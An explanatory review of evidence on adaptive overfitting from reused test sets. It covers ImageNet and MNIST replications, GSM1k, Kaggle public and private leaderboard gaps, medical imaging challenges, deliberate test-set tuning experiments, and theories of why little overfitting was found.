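With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 29% of the "matched" set would follow the unfiltered Flickr distribution. These values of α and β are illustrative, but the formula shows that the bias disappears only as the number of workers becomes very large.

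To measure the real bias, Engstrom's team collected ratings from 40 workers per image for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier measurements by Recht's team, the new images had appeared slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%. Both averages were higher in the new study, perhaps because it screened its workers. But the earlier ratings also showed the bias. When Engstrom's team repeated the matching with only five of those ratings per image, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

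They then estimated how models would score if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as the original:

| Method of correction | Average drop remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the images using the 40-worker ratings | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Fit a model of the true frequencies and the noise in the ratings | 3.6 points |

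The last estimate has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 points and leaves about 30% of the original drop unexplained. It depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but the leave-one-out method, which makes different assumptions, gives a similar estimate.

The correction also reduces the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Gains on the old test set therefore carry over at about their full value, although the data are also compatible with a slope of 0.92, at which later models would lose 8% of their gains. The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting shared by all models, some other difference between the images, or both. Engstrom and colleagues cannot separate these causes because nobody knows the population score for the original source.

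Other biases may explain part of the remainder. Some workers select images more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. Two generations of workers, possibly with different standards, had also approved the old images, while only the later generation had approved the new ones. None of this applies to CIFAR-10.1, which was built without selection frequencies.

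### The lost MNIST digits

Most of these difficulties would not arise if the original makers had drawn a second sample from the same pool and hidden it for years. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in use since the 1990s, comes close to having such a sample. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the original collection of handwriting, using a two-paragraph description of the processing and some old code. They adjusted their procedure until it reproduced the known training images, without consulting the test images.

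The reconstruction was accurate enough not to affect the scores. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, made errors on 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the reconstructed versions of the same digits. On the 50,000 recovered digits, its error rate was 1.08%. Other classifiers trained on MNIST also did slightly worse:

| Classifier | Error, official 10,000 digits | Error, recovered 50,000 digits |
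|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

The models ranked almost the same on the official and recovered digits, and the same model came first on both. The best combination beat nearest neighbours by 2.71 points on the official digits and 2.87 on the recovered ones, so the later progress was real. The best settings for nearest neighbours and the support vector machine were also the same on both sets. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but the official scores had shown no significant difference between those sizes.

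This is better evidence about shared overfitting than ImageNetV2 gives, because the old and new digits come from nearly the same source. Every classifier in the table has a higher error rate on the recovered digits, but by less than half a percentage point. Yadav and Bottou conclude that damage from reuse exists but is "far less severe than feared". The increase is not negligible, though, because the error rates are so low that the best combination makes a third more mistakes on the recovered digits.

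Reuse may not explain all of the increase in error. The nearest-neighbour method classifies a digit by comparing it with the most similar training digits and has little to tune, yet its error rises by almost as much as LeNet-5's. All the classifiers were tested on the same two samples, so they would all do worse on the recovered digits if the official 10,000 happened to be slightly easy. The official sample was also not fully random. Almost half of it consists of consecutive images from only 48 Census Bureau employees, although the classifiers make few errors on their neat handwriting.

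### Fresh tests for language models

Researchers have repeated the exercise with text. SQuAD, a benchmark from 2016, asks questions about short passages and scores the answers by F1, a measure of their word overlap with human answers. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared models and people on four new test sets and reports no evidence of adaptive overfitting. All the models lost F1 points, but how many they lost depended strongly on the source of the passages. Reuse of the old test set cannot explain that variation, because each model's old score is the same in every comparison. People performed consistently across the four new sets, while the models were much less robust on two of them.

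Results on fresh tests are harder to interpret for large language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, with scores on GSM1k, a new set in the same style. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8.0 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Llama 3 8B fell by 5.4 points and Gemma 7B by 4.3. The prompt and scoring rules were the same for both sets, so differences in prompting or scoring do not explain these drops.

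Such a drop can have at least three causes. The new problems may be harder, developers may have adapted their models to earlier GSM8k scores, or GSM8k problems may have entered the models' training text. Recht's team could search the image training sets for near-duplicates and use a model's age as a rough guide to how much its developers had adapted to the test set. A language model's age does not separate adaptation from contamination, because developers of later models have had more chance to benefit from earlier scores, and copies of the problems have also had longer to spread into the training text. A drop on GSM1k is therefore a reason to doubt the GSM8k score, but it does not by itself measure adaptive overfitting.

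### When the labels or the task change

The replications above collect new test items for an existing task. They can show that progress on ImageNet carries over to similar photographs with the same 1,000 classes, but a model might make such progress without becoming more useful for anything else.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabels ImageNet's validation images. Among the weaker half of the models, accuracy on the new labels rose almost linearly with accuracy on the original ones. The relation was weaker among the stronger models, and several of them agreed with the new labels better than the original labels did. Some later gains may therefore have come from reproducing patterns specific to the original labels. This need not involve adaptive overfitting, because a model can learn such patterns from the training set, and they would also raise its accuracy on fresh images labelled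 in the same way.

Results are mixed when the task itself changes. Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le retrained ImageNet models on other image datasets. According to Recht and colleagues' summary, models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on these datasets too, and the relation was roughly linear. The study reused existing test sets, so it could not rule out adaptive overfitting, but its results suggested that progress on ImageNet was useful elsewhere.

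In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs or classifying satellite images. On several datasets, models with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently perform better. For some tasks, training on altered copies of the images helped when a better network design did not. A higher ImageNet score can therefore reflect a real improvement on new ImageNet-like photographs and still be a poor guide to which model will work best on camera-trap photographs.

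## What do competition leaderboards and deliberate test-set tuning show?

The replications needed new test items, which were often harder than the old ones. Kaggle's public and private splits largely avoid this problem. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, which covered far more kinds of data and methods than the image replications.

### How the Kaggle study compared scores

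Kaggle gives participants the whole test set without labels and doesn't tell them which items count toward the public score. They submit predictions for every item, and the server records a public and a private score for each submission. The researchers could therefore estimate the adaptivity gap for every submission as its public score minus its private score.

Of the 1,461 competitions on Kaggle at the time, the team kept classification competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions and a widely used metric. Of these, 34 used accuracy, and the other 86 were split among four other metrics.

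For the accuracy competitions, the team first plotted each submission's public score against its private score. If participants were mostly fitting the public items, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. They then looked separately at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, which had probably adapted most. Finally, they calculated how likely a random split was to produce a gap between the two scores as large as the observed one, given a submission's total number of errors.

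### Small gaps in the accuracy competitions

These four accuracy competitions had the most submissions:

| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 (appendix: 696) | 249,343 (appendix: 696) |
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount image classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

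In all four, gains on the public items came with nearly equal gains on the private ones. The same pattern held in 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions.

Results were slightly more mixed among the top 10% of submissions. In the voting and Cdiscount competitions, their public and private scores were still almost the same. In the Allstate competition, where accuracy was around 55%, they scored about one point lower on the private items than on the public ones. In the speech competition, they scored about one point higher on the private items, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

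The comparison with random splits found more signs of overfitting. In most of the groups examined in these four competitions, more submissions than expected had gaps that a random split would rarely produce. Such gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which had adapted least. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, but so would selection inflation, because a lucky public score helps a submission into the top 10%.

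This comparison treats every submission as if it had its own random split, but all submissions to a competition share one. If that split favours a popular type of model, hundreds of similar submissions will show the same gap. The comparison also detects very small differences. With the Allstate competition's 198,856 test items, chance typically separates the two scores by only about a quarter of a point, so a gap of one point is highly significant.

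The voting competition was the only one where the score gaps across all submissions were roughly what random splits would produce. The strength of this evidence depends on which of the two published sizes is right. If each part had 249,000 items, chance gaps would be around 0.1 points, so even slight overfitting would be visible. With only 696 items in each, chance gaps could be close to three points and could hide it.

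A conference reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues suggested it would be more precise to conclude that there is strong evidence of mild overfitting than "little evidence" of it. That fits the accuracy results well. For most competitions, the gap averaged over all submissions was between −2 and +2 points, and these averages were spread about evenly around zero.

### Five exceptions among the accuracy competitions

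In five competitions, the average public score exceeded the private one by more than this. Their sizes and likely causes come from the appendix by Roelofs and colleagues:

| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Was the split random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 1,574 | 852 | 853 | No |
| DecMeg2014, decoding brain recordings | 4,507 | 1,745 | 2,313 | No |
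| PadhAI, text or non-text | 1,185 | 90 | 210 | No fault reported |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 3,307 | 209 | 209 | No fault reported |
| Prediction Reviews Sentiment Analysis (Light) | 3,528 | 400 | 100 | No fault reported |

The robot competition had the largest gap. Its data were recordings of a robot's acceleration, velocity and orientation. The floor sloped in some places, so orientation revealed information the organisers had not meant to provide. To limit this, they split the recordings into shorter sequences and assigned different ones to the public and private parts, which made the two parts differ systematically.

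DecMeg2014 had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people, and the organisers split the data by person. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the effective size of the test set was much smaller than 4,000.

In the other three competitions, the test sets were small. If the splits were random, the typical gap due to chance could be as large as 6.3 points for PadhAI, 4.9 for KaKR and 5.6 for the sentiment competition. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this noise, because they all share one split. Roelofs and colleagues add that in KaKR and the sentiment competition, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptive overfitting should be worst.

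Chance is therefore a plausible explanation, but it does not rule out overfitting. All three gaps went in the direction expected from overfitting, which would happen by chance one time in eight, since a random split should favour the private part as often as the public part. Roelofs and colleagues also point out that when the test set is very small, participants can more easily work out which items are public and then overfit to them.

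A small public test set did not always lead to a large gap. Six of the accuracy competitions with known sizes had fewer than 500 public items, and three of them are in the table. One of the other three was a sentiment competition with 50 public items, 50 private items and 1,770 submissions. Of the 26 larger competitions, only the robot and brain-recording ones were exceptions, and both had non-random splits.

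Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but they note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study. They base this number on a plot of average gaps against the combined size of the two parts. All five exceptions had far fewer than 10,000 items, but the plot cannot show how much of a small competition's gap came from adaptation.

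### Other metrics and faulty splits

Forty of the remaining competitions used AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Another 17 used MAP@K, which scores ranked lists, and 29 used one of two versions of log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Public and private scores mostly agreed in these competitions too. The dataset contained only each submission's overall scores, so the team could not calculate error bars or tell whether the greater variation among the top 10% came from chance.

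They identified 14 exceptions:

| Competition | Metric | Public items | Private items | Problem with the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectomics | AUC | 75,742 | 75,743 | Separate files revealed which part was which |
| DonorsChoose, KDD Cup 2014 | AUC | 11,193 | 33,579 | Probably split by date |
| Schizophrenia, MLSP 2014 | AUC | 0 | 119,749 | Non-random split of data from 58 people |
| BCI Challenge | AUC | 680 | 2,721 | Non-random split of data from 10 people |
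| TalkingData ad fraud | AUC | 3,382,284 | 15,408,185 | Accidental release of a second, larger test set |
| Microsoft Malware Prediction | AUC | 4,947,549 | 2,905,704 | Severe outliers only in the private part |
| KDD Cup 2012, Track 1 | MAP@K | 710,267 | 629,860 | Split by time, which participants knew |
| Event Recommendation | MAP@K | 10,238 | 10,238 | Release in separate stages |
| KDD Cup 2013, Track 1 | MAP@K | 2,244 | 2,244 | Release in separate stages |
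| Stack Overflow closed questions | Log loss | 0 | 81,686 | Same leaderboard for both parts |
| Fisheries Monitoring | Log loss | 1,132 | 13,021 | Release in two stages |
| Cervical Cancer Screening | Log loss | 589 | 3,943 | Release in two stages |
| Personalized Medicine | Log loss | 2,267 | 3,401 | Two stages, after a team found the first test labels online |
| Data Science Bowl 2017 | Log loss | Unknown | Unknown | Two stages with different data; outside training data allowed |

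The appendix lists these values as zero. Several of these test sets were very large, so size gives no protection when the public and private parts differ.

The team looked for these explanations after seeing unusual scores, and competitions with ordinary scores may have had similar faults that nobody looked for. The explanations are specific and mostly come from the competitions' own documentation and forums, but reuse may still have contributed to the gaps.

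Another reviewer objected to setting the non-random splits aside. Splitting brain recordings by person, as in DecMeg2014, is a realistic test if the method must later work on new people. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is a particular problem when the two samples differ slightly.

One example is the M5 competition, in which participants forecast Walmart's sales. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed, reports that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05. This raised their scores for the public period, and sales had also risen in June in earlier years. The trend did not continue in June 2016. Some of the top 100 teams fell far down the ranking, while teams that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The multipliers were right for the public period, so the loss came from a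 distribution gap, but leaderboard scores had encouraged teams to rely on a pattern that did not last.

Across all Kaggle competitions, Bönisch and Losaria find that public and private scores typically differ by 5–10% of the range of public scores. The earlier study found smaller gaps, but the results are compatible because Bönisch and Losaria ignore the direction of each difference, so chance errors do not cancel, and they include competitions whose private data come from a later period.

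### Medical competitions with few patients

A Kaggle competition in medical imaging provides more evidence about small samples. Participants had to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. Bönisch and Losaria report that only about 310 samples were available and that the leaderboard scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random submissions. The public ranking therefore mostly reflected noise and was of little use for choosing a method.

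Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight Kaggle challenges, five on diagnosis and three on outlining structures in images. They measured two quantities in each:

- The *evaluation noise* is the spread of the differences between public and private scores across submissions.
- The *winner gap* is the best algorithm's lead over the one at the edge of the top 10%.

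The noise was larger than the winner gap in five of the eight challenges, including those on schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the brain, so a different sample of patients could easily have produced a different winner. In a sixth, on outlining a collapsed lung, private scores were systematically lower than public ones, by more than the winner gap. Only the challenges on COVID-19 abnormalities and nerve segmentation had a winner gap larger than the noise.

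Noise of this kind would exist even if nobody had seen a leaderboard, so it is not itself adaptive overfitting, but it can inflate the scores of entries selected for ranking highest. The collapsed-lung challenge is better evidence of overfitting, although Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that a systematic shift can also come from a difference between the two datasets.

Published studies usually have no private test set to reveal such problems. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compiled 478 studies that used brain scans to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages, and the studies with more subjects tended to report lower accuracy. Larger studies include more varied patients, which makes the task harder. But selection inflation would produce the same trend, because lucky scores are more extreme in small samples.

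In *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*, Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022) used blind evaluation to test methods for predicting an autism diagnosis from brain scans. The public dataset included 1,150 people and the private one 967, and 61 teams made 589 submissions. Participants saw a cross-validated score on the public data, for which the server repeatedly trained their method on one part of those data and tested it on the rest. The organisers then trained each team's chosen method on all the public data and scored it on the private data.

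A combination of the ten best submissions reached an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the private data. Some earlier papers had reported accuracies above 95%, in one case using data from 50 autistic people and 42 controls. Traut and colleagues also found methods that did well in cross-validation on the public data but did not generalise. They regard this as overfitting, which occurred even though the prizes depended on private scores.

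The private data included patients from a Paris hospital that was absent from the public data. Traut and colleagues found that predictions were slightly better for that hospital than for the other private data (median AUC 0.81 against 0.77), so a distribution gap created by the new hospital does not seem to explain such failures. The combined predictor's AUC fell to 0.72 on an external sample of 628 people added after the challenge. Nobody had received feedback from either the private or the external data, so this second drop probably came from a distribution gap.

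The higher scores claimed in the literature may not come from repeated tuning. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (2026) attributes the gap between these scores and the blind challenge results to leakage, in which information about the evaluation data reaches the model beforehand. Leakage includes contamination. The autism challenge shows that unblinded scores on small medical datasets deserve suspicion, but it does not show how much of their inflation comes from reuse.

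### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Competitions do not show how the same methods would have scored if their developers had tuned them on separate data. In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues reported an experiment that makes this comparison directly. Each run had four steps:

1. They resampled a dataset to obtain new training, validation and test parts.
2. They drew 30 random configurations, each a combination of settings such as the learning rate, the length of training and the random seed.
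3. They trained a model with each configuration and scored it on both the validation part and the test part.
4. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compared the test scores of the two.

They did 30 such runs for each of eight network architectures on five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small set of artificial signals), and three language tasks. In one of the language tasks, MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

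| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST-1D | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for all three parts together | 60,000 | 4,000 | 4,076 |
| Runs in which both choices had the same test score | 48.3% | 41.2% | 12.9% |
| Share of those runs with the same configuration | 98.3% | 98.0% | 90.3% |
| Average gain from tuning on the test set | 0.12 points | 1.13 points | 1.28 points |
| Average run-to-run standard deviation | 0.25 points | 2.18 points | 1.34 points |

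On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set gained nothing in almost half the runs, nearly always because tuning on the validation part had selected the same configuration. Such runs were much rarer on MRPC. Fregonara and colleagues attribute the difference to small evaluation sets and noisy training on the language tasks. Size cannot fully explain it, because MNIST-1D had about as few examples as MRPC. The gap between configurations also matters, because a much better one will usually score highest on both the validation and test parts, while the choice between nearly equal ones depends on chance.

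The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. This is a weak finding, because the model with the best test score can't score lower on the test set than the other choice.

For CIFAR-10, the team also scored the chosen configurations on CIFAR-10.1, the replication set built by Recht's team, and the two choices did equally well to within the noise. Tuning on the test set had therefore raised the reported score without finding a noticeably better or worse configuration, so the gain here was essentially selection inflation. The configurations were drawn at random, independently of earlier scores, so the gain doesn't include what a researcher might add by building on lucky results.

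### Is the gain small compared with noise?

Run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy across the 30 runs. Each run uses new data and new configurations, so this noise reflects more than a change of random seed. The average gain from tuning on the test set was about half the noise on the two image benchmarks and 0.7 to 1.0 times the noise on the language tasks. On MRPC, the gain exceeded the noise for four of the eight architectures.

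This comparison makes the gain look less harmful than it is. Tuning on the test set only raises a score, whereas noise can raise or lower it and tends to cancel over many runs. Much of the noise also comes from resampling the data. Two methods scored on the same benchmark share its test items, so this noise affects them similarly and matters less to the difference between their scores.

The team also repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 configurations instead of 30, and enlarged the validation and test sets to 10,000 items each. The two choices still had the same test score in 53% of runs, compared with 57% before. Extra configurations should make disagreement more likely, but the larger test set should offset some of that effect, so the result doesn't show that extra tuning is harmless on a small test set.

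### When does tuning on the test set leave rankings intact?

Tuning on the test set hardly affected the order of the architectures. The ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and one language task. On each of the other two, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but the top architecture never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively benign if researchers do it for every method they compare, and encourage researchers to report it openly.

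Test-set tuning can change rankings when developers don't all tune alike. On MRPC, DeBERTa led RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. If RoBERTa alone had been tuned on the test set, it would have scored 87.1% and ranked first. On MNIST-1D, even the third-ranked network would have come first if it alone had been tuned this way. The same problem can arise when everyone tunes on the test set but one team tries 100 configurations and another tries five, because the best of 100 noisy scores is usually higher than the best of five.

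The rankings are also based on averages over 30 runs, each with its own test set. A normal benchmark has only one test set, so an architecture that happens to suit its items keeps that advantage however often its developers retrain it. The experiment is good evidence that tuning adds a similar amount to each architecture's average score, but weaker evidence that a ranking from a single small test set is reliable.

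Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search exploits a test set weakly, and that methods that learn from earlier evaluations could produce larger gains. Each of their estimates also covers one search by one team, not a whole community's cumulative reuse of a benchmark.

The experiment also covered a limited range of test-set sizes. Even the smallest benchmark, a language task called RTE, had 2,767 examples to divide between training, validation and testing. The experiment did not test methods with many settings on only 50 or 100 test items.

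## Why was so little overfitting found?

In theory, reuse should have made the popular test sets unreliable. When researchers see exact scores, adaptive overfitting can grow as √(k/n), where k is the number of evaluations and n is the number of test items, so a test set may become useless once k exceeds n. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it, as Moritz Hardt notes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Most of those papers must have involved many evaluations.

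Choosing the best of even a million methods fixed in advance would inflate scores on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images only a little. But new methods were also designed using earlier scores, and researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why this did so little extra harm. Mania and colleagues, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, expect the full answer to combine several of them.

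### Similar models make similar mistakes

The union bound adds up each method's risk of a misleading score as if those risks never overlapped. This overstates the total risk when the methods are similar. If two classifiers nearly always get the same items right, their scores can differ only because of the few items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. So if the first classifier's test score is close to its population score, the second's must be too.

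Mania and colleagues measure similarity as the probability that two models are both right or both wrong on an item. If models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, it would be

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

If two models with 75% accuracy made mistakes independently, they would be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of images. "Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" measured this agreement for all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models from the replication study by Recht and colleagues. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if these models' mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

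The difference between the scores of two equally accurate models has a standard deviation of √((1 − similarity)/n), where n is the number of test images. With 50,000 images, this is 0.17 points at 85% similarity and 0.28 points at 62%. Comparisons between similar models are more reliable because an unusually easy sample raises all their scores together. For the same reason, similarity does not reduce an error that all the models share.

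The team then calculated how many models could be tested on the ImageNet validation set with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's population accuracy. They assumed that each model has a population accuracy of 75.6% and that researchers choose all the models before testing any of them.

| Calculation | Models supported |
|---|---|
| Ordinary union bound | 257,397 |
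| Union bound with 85% similarity | About 1 million |
| The same, if models make unrelated mistakes on hard images | About 100 million |

The last row assumes that every model is right on the easy images and that mistakes on the others are independent. This is not exactly true, because real models also resemble one another on the hard images. Mania's team argue that this extra similarity probably makes the real number even higher, but Arora and Zhang object in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the assumption is difficult to verify. Their objection does not affect the fourfold improvement in the middle row, which depends only on the similarity between pairs of models.

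A fourfold improvement is small once researchers choose each method based on earlier scores, because the guarantee must then cover every method they could have tried. With exact scores on 50,000 items, there are already 2.5 billion possible methods after three rounds. Similarity helps much more if most of these methods are nearly identical classifiers. Mania and colleagues prove that if a small enough set of representative models covers all the possibilities, the number of adaptive evaluations a test set supports can grow with the square of its size, as it does with added noise. They did not measure whether real research meets this condition.

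Similarity was high in the one adaptive procedure examined, an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10. The 20 highest-scoring designs averaged 96.9% accuracy and 97.6% similarity, whereas similarity would have been about 94% if their mistakes were independent. The higher similarity let the test set support 12 times as many models. Methods chosen in response to earlier results can therefore stay very similar, at least when one program searches among related designs.

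Reusing a test set is more likely to cause overfitting when researchers compare methods that fail on different items. Mania's team leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar in their errors as image classifiers are.

### Many classes leave more to guess

The majority-vote attack relies on each item having only two possible answers, so learning that one is wrong reveals the other. On a task with 1,000 classes, a wrong guess rules out just one. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt studied how much this slows an attacker who starts with no information about the labels.

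Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gain over random guessing after k evaluations on n items with m classes is as follows:

| Case | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|
| Two classes, worst case | √(k/n) |
| m classes, efficient attack | √(k/n)/m |
| m classes, upper limit for any attack | √(k/(nm)) or k/n, whichever is larger |

The upper limit implies that, while k is below about n/m, an attacker needs at least m times as many evaluations with m classes as with two to achieve the same gain. The efficient attack, which works like the majority-vote attack but gives more weight to submissions that scored well, needs about m² times as many. In simulations with 100,000 items, the number of evaluations needed for a fixed gain grew roughly as m to the power 1.2 or 1.3.

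Real researchers rarely start from random guesses. The team therefore gave their attacker a standard ImageNet network with 75.1% accuracy and let it make 5,200 evaluations on the 50,000 images. They averaged the gains over ten simulated attacks:

| How the attacker used the network | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Took its class scores as a starting guess for every image | 0.42 points |
| Attacked only the 10,000 images on which it was least confident | 1.44 points |
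| Also chose only between its two most likely classes | 3.0 points |

The right class was among the network's top two for 85.3% of the images. Choosing between those two turned a 1,000-class problem into nearly a two-class problem for a fifth of the images. A test set's protection therefore depends on how many answers remain plausible for the difficult items, and this number can fall as models improve even though the list of classes stays the same.

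Even a deliberate attacker gained only three points from more than 5,000 evaluations. Feldman's team think a well-intentioned researcher is less likely to carry out such a sophisticated attack by accident.

However, having many classes does not reduce ordinary selection inflation. If a model has 75% accuracy on 10,000 items, its score has a standard deviation of 0.43 points whether the task has two classes or 1,000. The number of classes can't explain the Kaggle results either, because Roelofs and colleagues also found little overfitting in the 40 competitions scored by AUC, which have only two classes. This result counts against any explanation that applies only to tasks like ImageNet.

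### Researchers may respond only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt suggested that analysts may already behave roughly like the Ladder, responding only when a new score clearly beats the best so far. A researcher who ignores the exact scores of failed attempts learns little about the test items from them.

ImageNet accuracy rose by 26 whole percentage points from AlexNet to PNASNet. For a rough calculation, suppose researchers made 1,000 adaptive evaluations over this range and responded only when the best score passed another whole point. Most evaluations would then produce no response, so the union bound would have to cover about 10^53 possible methods, compared with about 10^4,700 if researchers responded to exact scores. With 50,000 test items, this lowers the bound on the worst error among the 1,000 scores from 33 points to about 3.5. With 1,000 items, the bound is still about 25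 points, so responding only to whole-point gains guarantees little on a small test set.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Blum and Hardt's replay of a Kaggle contest did not show how participants used their scores. Common software also behaves differently. For instance, the official PyTorch example keeps the highest-scoring version of a network, however small its lead.

Some language model developers also choose between variants based on small differences in score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing one that ranked second. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. This selection inflation occurs even if the developer learns nothing from the other 26 scores.

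*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models such behaviour as a game in which a benchmark's designer first chooses the evaluation rules, and developers then compete by devoting resources to improvements specific to that benchmark. These improvements need not be adaptive overfitting, because practising a task can also raise accuracy on fresh items of the same kind. But the model gives a reason to doubt that developers will hold back when they have much to gain from a high rank.

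### Old scores may lose their influence

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, look for realistic analysts somewhere between one who ignores every score and one who exploits them all. They describe an analyst's knowledge as a state h that changes after each answer a:

new state = ψ(h, a)

Her next evaluation depends on the past only through this state. An analyst with a recency bias gives less weight to older answers. Formally, if two analysts start from different states h and h′ and receive the same answer, the distance between their states shrinks at least by a factor λ:

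‖ψ(h, a) − ψ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

When λ is well below 1, early scores soon have almost no influence. Zrnic and Hardt can therefore replace the analyst with a simplified one who sees only the last few answers. They assume that knowledge has limited precision, like numbers stored in a computer, so states that are close enough count as the same. Under this assumption, the simplified analyst makes the same choices as the original, and the number of rounds of adaptation that matter stops growing with the total.

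After t rounds with d scores each, they can guarantee an error of about

√( K(λ)·d·log(t)/n ), where K(λ) = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

This again omits constants and some logarithms. The number of rounds appears only inside a logarithm, as it does for methods fixed in advance, but K grows quickly as λ approaches 1:

| λ | Rounds until an old difference shrinks to a thousandth | K(λ) |
|---|---|---|
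| 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 22 |
| 0.99 | About 690 | About 460 |
| 0.999 | About 6,900 | About 6,900 |

When λ reaches 1 − 1/t, which is 0.999 for 1,000 rounds, the guarantee is no better than for an unrestricted analyst.

Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for an analyst with an anchoring bias, who forms an opinion early and changes it less with each new answer. In both cases, they prove that there is an efficient way to answer the analyst's queries. This guarantee does not automatically apply to a leaderboard that publishes exact scores.

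Some algorithms fit these descriptions, including, in certain settings, gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. Zrnic and Hardt offer recency and anchoring, both from psychology, as plausible analogies for human researchers, not as measurements of how people use benchmarks. Arora and Zhang consider the hypothesis ultimately untestable and add that it gives no guidance on how to avoid or recognise overfitting.

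A score can also keep influencing a method after the researcher has forgotten it. In the example with 100 biographies, each version of the method kept the lucky changes from earlier versions, whether or not the researcher remembered why she had made them. Published code and default settings can preserve such choices for years. A realistic λ would have to account for the whole community and its software, and it may be much closer to 1 than a λ based on one person's memory.

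### A short recipe cannot contain much of the test set

The description-length explanation requires no assumption about how researchers behave. In an idea named after Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for years, Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. A developer must describe her method in enough detail for this referee to train a model that performs equally well.

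If b bits are enough to describe the method to the referee, it is one of at most 2^b methods that the referee could build from b-bit descriptions. This set of methods does not depend on the test items, so the union bound applies with 2^b methods, however many evaluations led to the final one. The resulting error bound is proportional to √(b/n).

A network's millions of adjustable weights do not count toward its description, because the referee trains the network himself on the public training data. He starts from his own random values, and the recipe must work for most starting values. He already knows the phrase "momentum 0.9", because that training technique predates ImageNet. Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling activations, came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on well-known test sets, so the developer must spell it out, which takes about 100 bits. The main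 sequence of layers in ResNet-152 takes another 86 bits.

The precise bound, for a failure risk δ, is

population error ≤ test error + √( 2·ln 2·p(1 − p)·(b + log₂(C/δ)) / n )

Here C is the maximum description length, which Arora and Zhang set at 5,000 bits, and p is the bound itself, found by solving the equation. The factor p(1 − p) makes the bound tighter for accurate models.

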